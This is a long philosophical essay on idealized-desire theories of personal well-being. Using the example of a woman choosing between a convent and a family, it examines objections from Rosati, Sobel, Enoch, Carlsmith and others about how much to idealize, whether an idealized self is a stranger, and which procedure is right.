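Yudkowsky questions the amnesia model's assumption that the correct judgment of a life is the one a person would make after living it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want anyone to treat this predictable craving as a reason to give him heroin now.

Yudkowsky proposes using the knowledge without taking on the craving. The procedure would predict how the addict would feel and what he would want, then evaluate that prediction by Yudkowsky's present values. Those values can include concern for whether his later self gets what it wants, so new desires may still count for something, but not with the force the addict would feel. He contrasts this with "direct empathy", in which the judge takes on a later self's urges at full strength.

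In Ruth's case, the procedure would predict the nun's devotion and the atheist's contentment, then determine what the thirty-year-old Ruth thinks of each. She doesn't have to forget anything or reconcile two religious outlooks. Yudkowsky also envisions an AI running an abstract model, so nobody has to live through the lives and risk going mad.

This seems to be the strongest reply to Sobel, and it is clearly right about heroin. Other changes are harder to judge. Someone bored by opera might come to love it after years of listening, and many people would say that this had enriched her life. Described neutrally, exposure in both cases creates a strong desire that the person doesn't have now, and she approves of it afterwards. If her present values include developing new tastes, the procedure can count the opera as good for her and exclude the heroin. But a narrow upbringing might leave someone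 without any such value, and the procedure would then limit her good to the tastes she happened to start with. Avoiding this would require a rule for telling enriching changes from corrupting ones, and a subjectivist can't get that rule from the badness of heroin.

Judging by present values also gives a special role to the moment when the procedure starts. Sobel further objects that a person's idealized selves at different times may disagree, and the heroin reply doesn't address that objection.

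Yudkowsky says he hasn't worked out how the procedure should represent a person's care for her future selves without adopting their desires. He also doesn't have a good idea of how something could have values about conscious experiences without having any experiences of its own. The second problem is close to Paul's worry. An abstract model might predict every word Ruth would say about prayer after forty years in the convent, but those predictions might still not be enough to tell what the prayer was worth to her.

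### Settling for less information

The other response is to drop the requirement of full information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. Rosati herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information, and Norlin thinks she might accept an account based on what a person is capable of knowing. Murphy similarly suggests that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape both Rosati's criticisms and Sobel's.

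Requiring only limited information would probably avoid this objection, since nobody has to live ten lives to be calm and well informed. Norlin regards the choice between full and limited information as mostly a matter of working out the details, once a theorist has decided whether the good is the same for everyone or relative to each person. But the details could greatly change the answer, because people with different information may want different things. Full information is a natural stopping point, while any smaller amount needs a cut-off. What Ruth is capable of knowing also depends on what she has experienced. A year as a novice might teach her to value silence so much that she could never really appreciate a noisy household, while a year of looking after her sister's children might do the reverse.

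## The objection that the idealized self would be a stranger

Suppose an idealized Ruth could take in all ten of her possible lives and stay sane, and that she advises the thirty-year-old Ruth to enter the convent. The younger Ruth might accept that this advice is extremely well informed and still wonder what it has to do with her, since it comes from someone whose tastes and temperament may be nothing like her own.

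### Why Ruth might not care

Rosati holds that a person's good must be able to matter to that person. If Ruth learned that she would want convent life under ideal conditions, this should move her at least somewhat, even if convent life itself still didn't appeal to her. Rosati argues that full-information accounts don't guarantee this.

Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her idealized self needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, and once it has empathy it will probably want her to stop. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic counterpart wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

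The pie example makes the objection look stronger than it is. An advisor who knows that the actual woman hates chocolate wouldn't recommend the pie, however much the advisor liked chocolate. The tactless woman is a harder case, and the force of the advice depends largely on what else she wants. If she is about to lose friends she values, the advisor can appeal to her wish to keep them, but if she wouldn't miss them, the advice rests on a concern she doesn't have.

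Rosati seems to accept something like this. According to Shemmer, she first says that Ruth could dismiss the advisor as "not really her", but then allows that the two needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense. The advisor's reactions can carry authority as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that made someone want a better-informed view. Murphy compares Rosati's objection to a complaint about Rawls, that a bargain between imaginary people doesn't bind real ones. Ruth may have more reason to listen to her advisor than real people have to honor an imaginary bargain, since she wanted to know what she would think if she understood her options better.

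Norlin leaves it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisors wanted for them. If he is right, a curious person's advisor could have authority over her while her incurious brother's equally well-informed advisor had little over him.

### How correcting a person changes her

Rosati also argues that informing someone changes her so much that we can't be sure it won't give her traits we would find repugnant. An idealized Ruth who remembers ten old ages and hundreds of funerals might be wise and patient, but she might also have stopped caring much about any particular death. A theorist could stipulate that she keeps a good character, but that requires a view about which characters are good, and a subjectivist wanted to derive such views from the procedure.

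This problem is hard to avoid by idealizing less, because each correction seems as reasonable as the one before. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, calls this a slippery slope. Most of the examples below are his.

| What the person lacks | Example | What the correction changes |
|---|---|---|
| A true belief | Cathy refuses to have a cat because she wrongly thinks she is allergic | One belief |
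| Information | Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat | What he knows about his options |
| Experience | A man believes his friends that opera would enrich his life, but has no desire to go | His memories and tastes |
| Training | A listener can't follow difficult music without years of study | Her sensibilities |
| A character trait | A man is too impatient to appreciate being a parent | His personality |

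In the last row of the table, the theorist is choosing a personality. Noggle says that if he became more spiritual he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly he might leave philosophy for an MBA. We can judge beliefs by whether they are true, but we have no similar test for personality traits that doesn't already assume what makes a life go well. Noggle quotes the philosopher Mark Johnston, who thinks someone told that an ideal observer disagrees with her can answer "So what?" without showing contempt for reason.

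Noggle suspects that people slide down the slope because they treat desire too much like belief. What is true for one person is true for everyone, so the ideal conditions for forming beliefs can remove whatever is peculiar to one person's point of view. Well-being is different, since what makes Cathy better off may do nothing for Dave.

These cases illustrate Loeb's dilemma, which is that more idealization removes more error but weakens the link to the actual person. Some corrections weaken that link more than others. When Cathy learns that she isn't allergic to cats, she keeps her tastes and traits and can now act on a fondness for cats that she already had. The link weakens much faster when corrections replace the tastes and traits she would use to judge whether they were improvements.

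### Better off dead

Sobel suggests that an idealized self who has known a near-perfect existence might conclude that her limited actual self would be better off dead. He compares this to how people might see their own lives after an accident that caused severe brain damage. They might judge such a life by how much they had lost, while someone who had always lived with the same limits might be quite content. Sobel accepts that death is sometimes good for a person, but he objects that the idealized self would reach this verdict by comparing the actual self's life with her own.

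Yudkowsky suggests that the problem comes from how people evaluate losses. According to prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, and a loss hurts roughly 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases.

A calculation shows how this could go wrong. Suppose Ruth's life is worth 50 on a scale where death is 0, and her idealized self is used to 100. To her idealized self, her life is a loss of 50, which feels like −100 to −125 because losses get extra weight. If it scores death as 0, on the grounds that a dead person feels no loss, death seems better. But it has then measured her life from 100 and death from a different point. Measured from 100, death is a loss of 100, which feels like −200 to −250, and Ruth's life comes out well ahead. The extra weight on losses doesn't matter much to the mistake, because even without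 it her life would score −50 and death 0.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to convert these relative judgments into judgments about outcomes. He points out that any procedure would have to do this anyway, because experimenters can exploit judgments of gain and loss to produce circular preferences like Francene's. He would then give the idealized self an accurate model of the original person, so it could recognise how much joy a modest improvement would bring her.

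This corrects the mistake in the calculation, but the new scale still needs a zero, the point above which life is worth living. An idealized Ruth might feel no loss but have come to think that a life without certain rare experiences isn't worth living. If the procedure sets the zero by the actual Ruth's view, that judgment doesn't count against her life. The idealized self's wider experience then has no effect on where the zero is set, which most people would probably accept.

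*Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of Sobel's article, dismisses the possibility that an ideal judge would wish us dead, calling it obvious anthropomorphism. That criticism is fair if the judge is an abstract calculation. It is less helpful to someone who thinks the idealized self can speak for Ruth because it shares her psychology, since people grieve for lost abilities.

### Galaxy Joe and the fully informed dog

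In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith takes the demand for full information literally. He doubts that any ordinary human could meet it, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. They compute something that Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe warily compares it to happiness and to abstract jazz, but when Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says that the closest short answer is no. He also tells Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be an absurdly serious mistake.

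By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process. But he would also agree with the result of a process that had ruined his judgment, so this agreement gives him little reason to trust galaxy Joe. He adds that it may not matter whether galaxy Joe is literally the same person. A subjectivist could require only a looser psychological connection, but would then have to say how loose it could be.

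Carlsmith raises the same doubt about other starting points. One could build a galaxy-sized mind from a dog, an ant or even a rock. But it seems strange to ask the mind built from a dog whether to have that dog put down, and Carlsmith wonders what makes humans different. He describes this as a hazy worry, not a precise objection.

We can make the objection more precise by asking how much the original creature contributes to what its idealized self would value. Fido hates the vet, but he would presumably put up with an injection if he understood that it would stop his pain. That seems a reasonable claim about his good, because it relies on something he already wants. But whether a fully informed Fido would value poetry depends on how someone designs the enhanced mind, because the real dog contributes almost nothing to the answer. An ant would contribute even less, and a rock would contribute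 nothing.

This matters for how we interpret stability. If a procedure turned every dog, ant and human into the same mind with the same values, the result of V = F(p, t, i, o, r) would be perfectly stable, since changing the person would make no difference. Someone who believes in objective values might think that all these minds had discovered the truth, but a subjectivist would have to conclude that the procedure no longer measured any particular individual's good.

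Unlike dogs, humans can care what they would think if they knew more. Carlsmith gives considerable weight to an imaginary "ghost" of himself, which can travel anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but isn't much cleverer than he is and can't modify itself. He trusts it more because it is so ordinary. When he imagines letting the ghost copy itself, alter its mind and build a civilization, he is strongly inclined to defer to it early on, but grows less confident as the ghosts become harder to understand.

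### An advisor who cares

A natural reply is that the idealized Ruth, unlike an ordinary stranger, remembers being Ruth and wants things to go well for her, so she will adjust her advice to suit Ruth's tastes and limits. Railton's formula seems to rely on this, since it concerns what the informed self wants the actual self to want.

Shemmer objects that the formula doesn't say how the informed self should make the adjustment. In his example, John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. The extra cleaning would suit John, but his wanting it doesn't show that it is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if an informed self wanted leisure for itself and hard work for its original, we would suspect it of malice before concluding that hard work was good for the original.

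Requiring the advisor to be benevolent is the obvious fix, but it makes the theory circular, because being benevolent towards Ruth means trying to promote her well-being, which the theory was supposed to explain. Shemmer thinks a milder rule fails in the same way. Under this rule, the advisor recommends whatever it wants for itself, except things the actual person wouldn't enjoy, such as expensive wine that she can't tell from cheap wine. The rule already assumes that enjoyment is part of her good. The circularity matters less if we only want to discover Ruth's good, because a kind and well-informed friend can be an excellent guide to it without defining it.

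Shemmer suggests that the advisor may recommend only what it could in principle justify to someone whom the actual person has good reason to trust. He describes an informed self who has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The convert wants his actual self to follow him, but it would be unreasonable for the actual self to convert just because he heard this. Galaxy Joe's advice would probably fail this test too, since he admits that he can't explain the appeal of his world. But Shemmer thinks the resulting theory conflicts with ordinary intuitions about what is good for people.

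Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati differently. Rosati claims that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, which leaves little room for her ideals about what kind of person to become, but Beaulieu counts those ideals among her motives. If the tactless woman has always wished she were kinder, an empathetic advisor represents someone she hopes to be, and its advice has a claim on her. This seems right, but it helps only people who aspire to be more like the advisor they would get, and few people aspire to be more like galaxy Joe.

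### Small steps

Shemmer's appeal to a trusted third party suggests a way to reach more distant selves. Carlsmith may have no reason to trust galaxy Joe directly, but he could trust a slightly wiser Joe, who could trust one slightly wiser still. A reader commenting on *On the limits of idealized values* proposes taking "little baby steps", with the self at each step ratifying the next. The hope is to avoid relying on a procedure merely because the selves it produces approve of it, since even brainwashing might produce such approval. Each self would judge a small change from a position it still understands, and would help decide how to idealize further.

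Small steps can still add up to a large change. Suppose a person has 100 commitments, each of which she either holds or rejects, and each step reverses one. Every self then agrees with its successor on 99 of the 100. If no step undoes an earlier one, the final self after 100 steps disagrees with the original about everything. If each step instead reverses a commitment at random, the two disagree on about 43 of them on average after 100 steps. With more steps the average approaches 50, the same as if the final self's commitments had been chosen by coin toss. Two chains from the same starting point can also lead to opposite selves. If each chain reverses a different 50 commitments, the two final selves disagree about all 100.

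The idealized self could still be a stranger even if each self approves the next change, because the original self might not approve of the later ones. A mother who gives an eleventh of her spending to strangers and the rest to her children might decide that the strangers' share is a little low and raise it by one percentage point. Her next self might make the same judgment, and so on until her children get nothing. The original mother approved only the first change and would probably be horrified by the last. Asking ten copies of her to spend a thousand years checking each step might catch errors of reasoning, but by the fiftieth step the copies would share the fiftieth self's outlook.

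Some large changes in what a person wants are welcome, such as coming to love opera, and others aren't, such as becoming addicted to heroin. A four-year-old who wants to live on sweets may become, through many small steps, an adult who wants almost nothing she wanted then, and we don't usually regard the adult as a stranger to the child. But a gambler may also approve each slightly larger stake, so a person's approval of every step doesn't show whether the whole change is growth or corruption.

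The comment that proposes small steps claims much less for them than this test demands. It recommends them as a useful heuristic, especially for people too busy averting disasters or fighting each other to think well, and denies that idealization defines goodness. It also predicts that they will become much less useful once the first few have fixed the most obvious problems. Carlsmith agrees that it would be reasonable to defer to such a process. Even an early step can favour one side of a divided person, though. A month of silent retreat might sound to Ruth like a neutral way to clear her head, but it could strengthen her devout side before she has weighed anything.

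The drift is limited if each step is at most half as large as the previous one, because the total change then stays below twice the first step. The steps might shrink this way when they correct factual errors, since a person can run out of errors, but it is harder to see why they would when they address questions about what to value. Another way to limit the drift is to let the original self veto any later self that differs too much from her. This would stop the mother from abandoning her children, but it might also have stopped the four-year-old from growing up.

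Noggle's theory of the self suggests a more selective limit. He distinguishes the central concerns that make someone who she is from more peripheral ones, so Ruth could let her tastes change freely but reject any step that altered a central concern. This would prevent much of the drift she has reason to fear, but only if she knows which concerns are central, and a woman choosing between a convent and a family may not know that yet.

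## The objection that nothing settles which procedure is the right one

A rule that lets the original Ruth veto distant selves could leave her with different values than a rule that protects her central concerns. A theorist who adopts either rule has to explain why it determines what is good for her. Someone who thinks value is independent of attitudes can answer that the best rule is the one most likely to lead Ruth to the truth about her good. A subjectivist can't give that answer, because under subjectivism there is no such truth until some procedure has fixed it.

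In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) uses a comparison with maintaining a watch to argue that subjectivists have no good reason to idealize people in the first place, whatever the procedure.

### The four answers Enoch considers

As Sobel summarizes the argument, subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to let a person's actual desires determine her good, since those are the desires that move her, but the results are hopeless. Idealized desires give better results, but all the good reasons for preferring them seem to assume that value was already there to be detected.

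Enoch considers how a subjectivist might answer the objection. An objectivist can say that calm and well-informed people are better at seeing what is good. A subjectivist needs a different answer, and might say that idealized accounts fit our judgments about what benefits people. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but replies that many theories could fit those judgments. A long enough list of everything good for Ruth would fit them too, and nobody would think that the list *made* those things good.

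The philosopher David Lewis suggested appealing to ordinary practice. When people aren't sure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully and trust the desires that result. Enoch accepts that people do this, but thinks the best explanation is that they believe, perhaps falsely, that imagination helps them detect values that already exist.

The subjectivist's remaining option is to revise ordinary thought, admitting that people are confused about value and offering a replacement that keeps what was useful in the old practice. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't damage this answer. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, because Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit. But revision helps less with choosing a procedure, since there may be several good ways to revise a confused practice.

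### Wanting the thing itself

Sobel also offers an answer that Enoch doesn't consider. Suppose Ruth longs to enter the convent, which she pictures as long afternoons of reading by a window, when in fact the days are mostly laundry and shared meals. Sobel accepts that she wants convent life in an ordinary sense. But if her desire would vanish once she had an accurate picture, he thinks it is not genuinely a desire for convent life as it is. People make a similar point when they get what they asked for and say they didn't "really want" it.

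This allows Sobel to accept part of the watch comparison. The idealization aims at something independent of Ruth's desires, namely what life in the convent would be like, not how valuable it would be. A forecast of that life can be wrong about details such as the laundry, even if nothing is good for Ruth until she wants it.

Sobel also doubts that idealizers rig their theories to get the answers they like. Critics of full-information accounts often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. Someone trying to rig the result would have chosen a procedure with a more predictable outcome.

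Enoch also claims that actual desires are the default for a subjectivist, because only they guarantee that a person's good isn't alien to her. Sobel finds this unconvincing. When visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, the desires they form after hearing the answer are still their own. And some actual desires do feel alien to the people who have them, as Harriet's sadism does to her, yet a view that counts every actual desire must count her sadistic ones.

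I would be a mistake to expect more from this reply than it can give.

Sobel's answer explains why Ruth should have accurate information, but it is less clear that it identifies a single procedure. Arthur Ripstein objected that there are too many possible idealizing conditions to choose among without looking at their results, and that judging the results requires an independent standard. Sobel replies that accuracy can guide the choice. In his ice-cream test, for example, the taster should be about equally hungry when tasting each flavour. But accuracy doesn't determine how hungry she should be. She might prefer chocolate when she is hungry and lemon when she is full. Both tests are fair and give her accurate impressions, so the tester can only report two results. Ruth's preferences could differ in the same way between her devout moods and her restless ones.

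Theorists who want an accurate forecast also set different requirements. Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine her options accurately. Sobel adds that the aim of accurate forecasting justifies an idealization only to the extent that it can provide such a forecast, and his earlier objections to serial lives and amnesia suggest that it often can't.

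In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, Enoch begins by observing that people who ground value in our responses rarely count all of our actual responses.

### Idealizing for a different reason, or not at all

The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have missed that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. In his view, the central idea of subjectivism does require idealizing people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think.

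Idealizing Ruth could clarify what she already cares about, or it could make her care about new things. Suppose she has never asked herself whether she values solitude for its own sake or only as a rest from a noisy job. Helping her work this out would do the first, and a subjectivist has reason to want that, since Ruth's attitudes are supposed to determine her good. Giving her forty years of convent memories might do the second, which needs a separate defence. The line between the two is not always sharp, because if Ruth has no settled view about solitude, helping her clarify her view may amount to helping her form one.

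Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, defends the more radical option of not idealizing at all. On this theory, a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she actually desires. She doesn't have to absorb several lives or take advice from an idealized self who is like a stranger to her, and there is no idealizing procedure to choose.

Murphy argues that the simple theory has a principled way to handle desires that rest on mistakes, and that a false belief in a desire's history is no reason to discount it. A blog post, *desires based on false beliefs* (2010), makes a similar case by separating conditional desires from unconditional ones. Suppose a man wants to harm Joe but would lose that desire if he learned more about him. If he wants to harm Joe only on the condition that Joe betrayed him, and Joe didn't, then harming Joe wouldn't give him what he wants. If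 he wants to harm Joe regardless, the post holds that a subjectivist should count the desire, even though new information would remove it. Neither case gives a subjectivist a reason to switch to informed desires.

This handles many mistakes, but most philosophers have thought the simple theory gives bad desires too much weight. Heathwood, who has tried to defend theories of this kind, reports that Robert Adams called the problem their "gravest disadvantage" and that James Griffin called it "overwhelming". The man who has never wanted pineapple is also a problem for the theory, because he doesn't have even a conditional desire for it. A defender can say that the man wants to enjoy his food and that pineapple is a means to this. Sobel thinks a version that counts only actual *intrinsic* desires, which he attributes to Donald Hubin, might fit our judgments as well as idealized accounts do. But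 anyone who counts only some actual desires has to explain why those ones count, which is a smaller version of the problem Murphy hoped to avoid.

The theory faces a further problem if it extends to morality. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that if disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for a person, her moral attitudes can't be mistaken. Changing them would never improve them, and she would have no reason to reflect. The simple theory of well-being allows for some error, since people can be mistaken about how to get what they want. But when Francene's three travel preferences form a cycle, the theory gives her no basis for choosing except those same preferences.

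### A novel and a machine

An example from *On the limits of idealized values* shows why a subjectivist can't just say that the procedure should give people insight and avoid manipulating them. In the example, a novel would turn an altruist into an egoist without telling her anything false. She now regards this as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read the novel, she would think it had shown her a more compelling way to live. She can predict this change perfectly before she opens the book, but she can't learn from the prediction which view is right.

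The other is the bliss machine, which wins its users over by sending very strong reward signals to their brains. This is harder to dismiss as addiction because Carlsmith stipulates that the signals are not different in kind from those produced by travel, good food or falling in love, and people don't usually dismiss what they learn from falling in love. Someone who now cares about many things besides pleasure would come out of the machine caring mostly about the machine. He may have been corrupted or may have discovered how good the experience is relative to him.

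Sobel's reason for idealizing seems to require this man to enter the machine, because an accurate forecast has to include what the bliss feels like, and he may not be able to imagine that from outside. But once he has felt it, he can't easily tell whether he wants more because of what it was like or because the rewards have changed what he wants, and the forecast is equally accurate in both cases.

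Carl Shulman helped develop a possible test, which is whether the influence would have worked whatever its message. If an orator could talk anyone into anything, his having persuaded you of something is little reason to accept it. But the novel passes this test, because it works through what it says about egoism, and love of wherever one happened to grow up fails it. We also usually distrust the orator because he can lead us away from the truth, for example by persuading us that two plus two is five. A subjectivist can't distrust the novel for that reason, because subjectivists think there is no independent truth about egoism for it to lead anyone away from.

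Another test would be whether the change lasts after the person has heard the best arguments against it. That might detect a novel that changed someone's values only by putting them in a passing mood. It wouldn't detect an influence that also made people unresponsive to those arguments, and from the outside they would look much the same as people who had reached a firm commitment through insight.

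### Choosing without consulting the person

Carlsmith considers three ways to pick a procedure. A theorist could choose one without reference to the person's attitudes, based on the attitudes the person actually has, or based on those the person would have once idealized.

Full information is the most promising candidate for a procedure that suits everyone. Carlsmith sees its appeal, because if there are no independent values, someone with full information has nothing left to learn from the world and no longer needs to put off deciding. His fairly minor worry is that some people don't want the truth. A man might prefer to stop inquiring and keep a few comforting illusions, and it is not obvious that his good should depend on what he would want if someone forced the facts on him.

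The more serious problem is that facts don't settle every choice about how to idealize people. Subjectivists usually start from David Hume's thought that facts about the world can't tell people what to want for its own sake. If the facts Ruth already knows can't do this, it is hard to see why the facts she doesn't know would. A theorist can add conditions, such as empathy, a vivid imagination or the absence of bias, but each needs a defence. For example, a bias in estimating distances is a tendency to miss the true distance, but it is unclear what a bias in valuing things would be if there were no correct valuation to miss.

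Reflective equilibrium has the same difficulty, because someone has to decide how much weight to give to simple principles and how much to particular judgments. Suppose one moral theory has a single principle and fits nine of Giovanni's ten judgments, while another has six principles and fits all ten. If each theory gains a point for every judgment it fits and loses λ points for every principle it uses, the simpler theory scores 9 − λ and the other scores 10 − 6λ, so the simpler theory wins whenever λ is greater than 0.2.

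Nick Beckstead suggested using the standards that work in subjects with right answers, such as physics and mathematics. In physics, a researcher could set λ by checking which value led to the best predictions. Carlsmith asks why the same value should apply to ethics. Simplicity may be a virtue in science because the truth there is often simple, but on a subjectivist view there is no independent truth about value for simplicity to be evidence of.

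Some people imagine many copies of a person debating each other and then voting. The voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose nine copies of Ruth rank three lives as follows.

| Copies | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Convent | Family | Sea |
| 3 | Sea | Family | Convent |
| 2 | Family | Sea | Convent |

If the life with the most first choices wins, Ruth should enter the convent. If the copies eliminate the life with the fewest first choices and vote again, family life drops out and the sea beats the convent by five votes to four. If they compare the lives in pairs, family life wins, beating the convent by five to four and the sea by six to three. All nine copies could be fully informed and agree about everything except how to rank the three lives. A theorist who says they should use the best voting rule has to explain what makes it best, and that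 is likely to involve a value judgment, for example about how much second choices should count.

### Letting the person choose

Since the facts don't pick out a procedure, it seems natural to let the person choose one. Yudkowsky's CEV does this in part, because it is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. On this approach, Ruth's idealized self is calm and empathetic because she admires and trusts those qualities.

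But Ruth may be as divided about procedures as she is about lives. She may trust silence and prayer just after church, and argument with her friends just after dinner with them. These methods could favour different lives, and she can't use the best method to choose between them because she doesn't know which is best. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to settle the matter by voting under the best rule. He suggests that someone's choice of method might even depend on the weather, on breakfast, or on which books they had read and in what order.

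A defender might reply that Ruth is already following a definite method for working out her values, even if she couldn't describe it. Her values would then be like the answer to a long sum she hasn't finished, unknown but already determined. Carlsmith doubts that most people have such a method. Ruth would do something in any particular situation, but some of what she did would be noise or error. Someone has to decide which parts of her behavior count as the method, and that decision could affect the answer.

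Even if Ruth clearly preferred one procedure, letting that preference control all her others would need the same defence as letting Harriet's wish override her sadism. Suppose Ruth cares about being consistent but also hopes to have both solitude and children, and she can be consistent only by giving up that hope. She must give it up if consistency is a requirement, but she might reasonably accept some inconsistency if consistency is one value among many.

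This approach also implies that Ruth can't be wrong about procedures. Yet people do criticize their own methods. If Ruth learned that her favourite way of reflecting would lead her to stop caring about her sister, she might well decide something was wrong with it. Other people would sincerely choose to settle their beliefs early and never look at contrary evidence. Anyone who calls this a mistake, on the grounds that they wouldn't choose it if they knew better, is no longer letting those people's actual attitudes decide which procedure is right.

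In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe tries to derive the standard from a community's habits of judgment. He builds on Adam Smith, who noticed that people see themselves through the eyes of those who judge them, but discover that real judges are often ill-informed or have something to gain. Since people want to deserve praise and not just receive it, they learn to imagine a bystander who knows the facts and has no stake in the matter. This account explains, without appealing to independent moral facts, why information and impartiality belong in the procedure, and the resulting judge is still recognizably human. Ben-Moshe contrasts this judge with the ideal observer of Roderick Firth, who thought that any plausible description of such an observer would partly describe God.

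The proposal seems to be a good answer to the charge that the conditions are arbitrary, but it is only a theory of moral judgment. An impartial bystander might tell Ruth what she owes her sister and still have little to say about whether she should become a nun. The proposal also needs an extra step to escape local prejudice, because a bystander imagined by slaveholders might consider only the interests of other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a universal spectator, who considers everyone the action affects, and argues that any narrower limit would be arbitrary. But if a slaveholder refused to take this step, his society's own standards could not show that he was making a factual error unless they already implied that slaves counted.

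### Letting the idealized self choose

The remaining option is to use the procedure that Ruth would choose if she were idealized. This is circular, since we have to know how to idealize her before we can find out what she would choose. One way to avoid the circularity is to look for a procedure that would produce a version of Ruth who endorses having gone through it.

Carlsmith objects, however, that "self-ratification is too cheap," since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing. The altruist's novel raises the same problem. If two procedures differ only in whether they include reading the novel, the self that results from each would probably judge its own procedure to be the better one.

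| The self who read it prefers | The self who didn't prefers | Procedures that approve of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Not reading | Both |
| Reading | Reading | Only reading |
| Not reading | Not reading | Only not reading |
| Not reading | Reading | Neither |

Carlsmith's example, as he describes it, belongs in the top row, where both procedures pass, so the test doesn't settle which one is right. In the bottom row, neither passes, because each self wishes it had gone through the other procedure. In the middle rows, only one passes, but it may not be a good one. A procedure that leaves people open-minded may also leave them with doubts about how they reached their views, while indoctrination can remove those doubts. Careful reflection could then fail the test while the cult's indoctrination passes.

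A theorist could try to mix actual and idealized attitudes by starting with a procedure Ruth trusts now and adding checks to catch its mistakes. Carlsmith finds it hard to say where the checking should stop. If ten copies of a person should spend a thousand years reviewing each step, why not a hundred copies, or a billion years? The reviewers can make mistakes too, so their steps also need review. If each review takes 100 steps, one original step leads to 100 steps of review, then 10,000, then a million. Someone using the procedure to *estimate* her values can stop when further review isn't worth the effort. But if the procedure defines her values, any mistakes left when the review stops early become part of the definition.

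Where the checking stops might not matter if further checks eventually no longer changed the answer. Some philosophers are also willing to accept several procedures at once, provided that the procedures agree about enough. Carlsmith allows that answers may converge in this way, but a theorist would still have to say what kind of checking to extend without limit. That choice can matter, as the example of the novel shows. Even over a billion years of checking, copies of the altruist who haven't read the novel may keep confirming that she was right not to read it, while copies who have read it keep confirming that she should.

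## The view that an unsettled answer is acceptable or is completed by choice

If reading a novel would turn an altruist into an egoist, her idealized selves may never agree. A subjectivist can admit this without giving up the theory. Perhaps what is good for her is unsettled where those selves disagree, or perhaps it is unsettled only until she settles it by choosing.

### What every idealized self agrees on

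No exact number of lost hairs makes a man bald, but some men are clearly bald, and nobody gives up the word because of the others. *On the limits of idealized values* suggests that an idealizer might take a similar attitude to value. Call a procedure admissible if it qualifies as well as any other. We can then make the suggestion precise:

x is determinately better than y for a person if and only if every admissible procedure produces a self who ranks x above y.

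Where the selves disagree, it is indeterminate which option is better, but this doesn't mean that the options are equally good. If two lives were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly larger library in the convent, would make it the better life. But selves who disagree strongly about two lives will usually still disagree after so small a change.

Suppose there are three admissible procedures for idealizing Ruth, and her options now include staying in her job at an insurance office.

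| Idealized self | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Convent | Family | Sea | Office |
| B | Family | Convent | Office | Sea |
| C | Family | Sea | Convent | Office |

All three selves prefer family life to both the sea and the office, and the convent to the office, but they disagree about the other three of the six possible pairs. Even so, neither the sea nor the office can be Ruth's best life, because family life is determinately better than both. It is determinate that her best life is either the convent or family life, since every self puts one of them first, but it is indeterminate which.

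That provides quite a lot of guidance. If Ruth is about to sign on with a ship, she is making a mistake by the standards of every self she might defer to. Carlsmith suggests that, from his present perspective, any of his plausible idealized selves might create a better world than he would without further reflection. If so, he has reason to defer to one of them even if he can't say which is best.

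But the selves may agree about much less than this. If a fourth self ranks the sea first, then the office, then the convent, then family life, it disagrees with the others on all three pairs that they agreed about, so nothing is settled any more. Excluding this self as eccentric, as most people would like to do, requires a standard of admissibility, and the lack of such a standard caused the problem.

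One reply is to require a large majority instead of unanimity. With four options, any requirement above three-quarters still rules out circular rankings like Francene's, because a self with a consistent ranking can agree with at most three of the four steps in a circle. But whether there is a large enough majority depends on how we count the selves. If a theorist divides one procedure into ten slightly different versions, its share of the vote grows. The reply therefore works best where nearly all the selves agree under any sensible way of counting them, as they presumably would about torturing cats. It is less likely to help with a choice between the convent and a family.

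Vagueness is also a bigger nuisance for Ruth than it is with baldness. We can usually leave open whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but Ruth has to live some life, and if she learns that the best one is indeterminate, she still won't know what to do.

### Choosing an idealized self

In 2022, the philosopher A. Horne argued that this is a serious problem for subjectivists. Horne is happy with tossing a coin to choose between two boxes of cereal but thinks it is far too casual a way to choose between two lives.

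Joshua Gert suggested that subjectivists should face fewer of these cases than objectivists, because someone's desires may all be comparable in strength, whereas objective values may be too different to compare. Horne replies that idealization adds options as well as removing them. Learning what fame is like might end a person's wish to be a famous athlete, but learning about Morris dancing might reveal a pastime she would love and had never considered.

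Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and intellectual stimulation, and has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She might do equally well as a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. She might also find companionship and an overwhelming sense of purpose in blowing up power stations. An objectivist can exclude that life because it is wrong to risk killing people, but a subjectivist can exclude it only if something in Greenie's own outlook counts against it. Subjectivists may therefore end up accepting more options than objectivists do.

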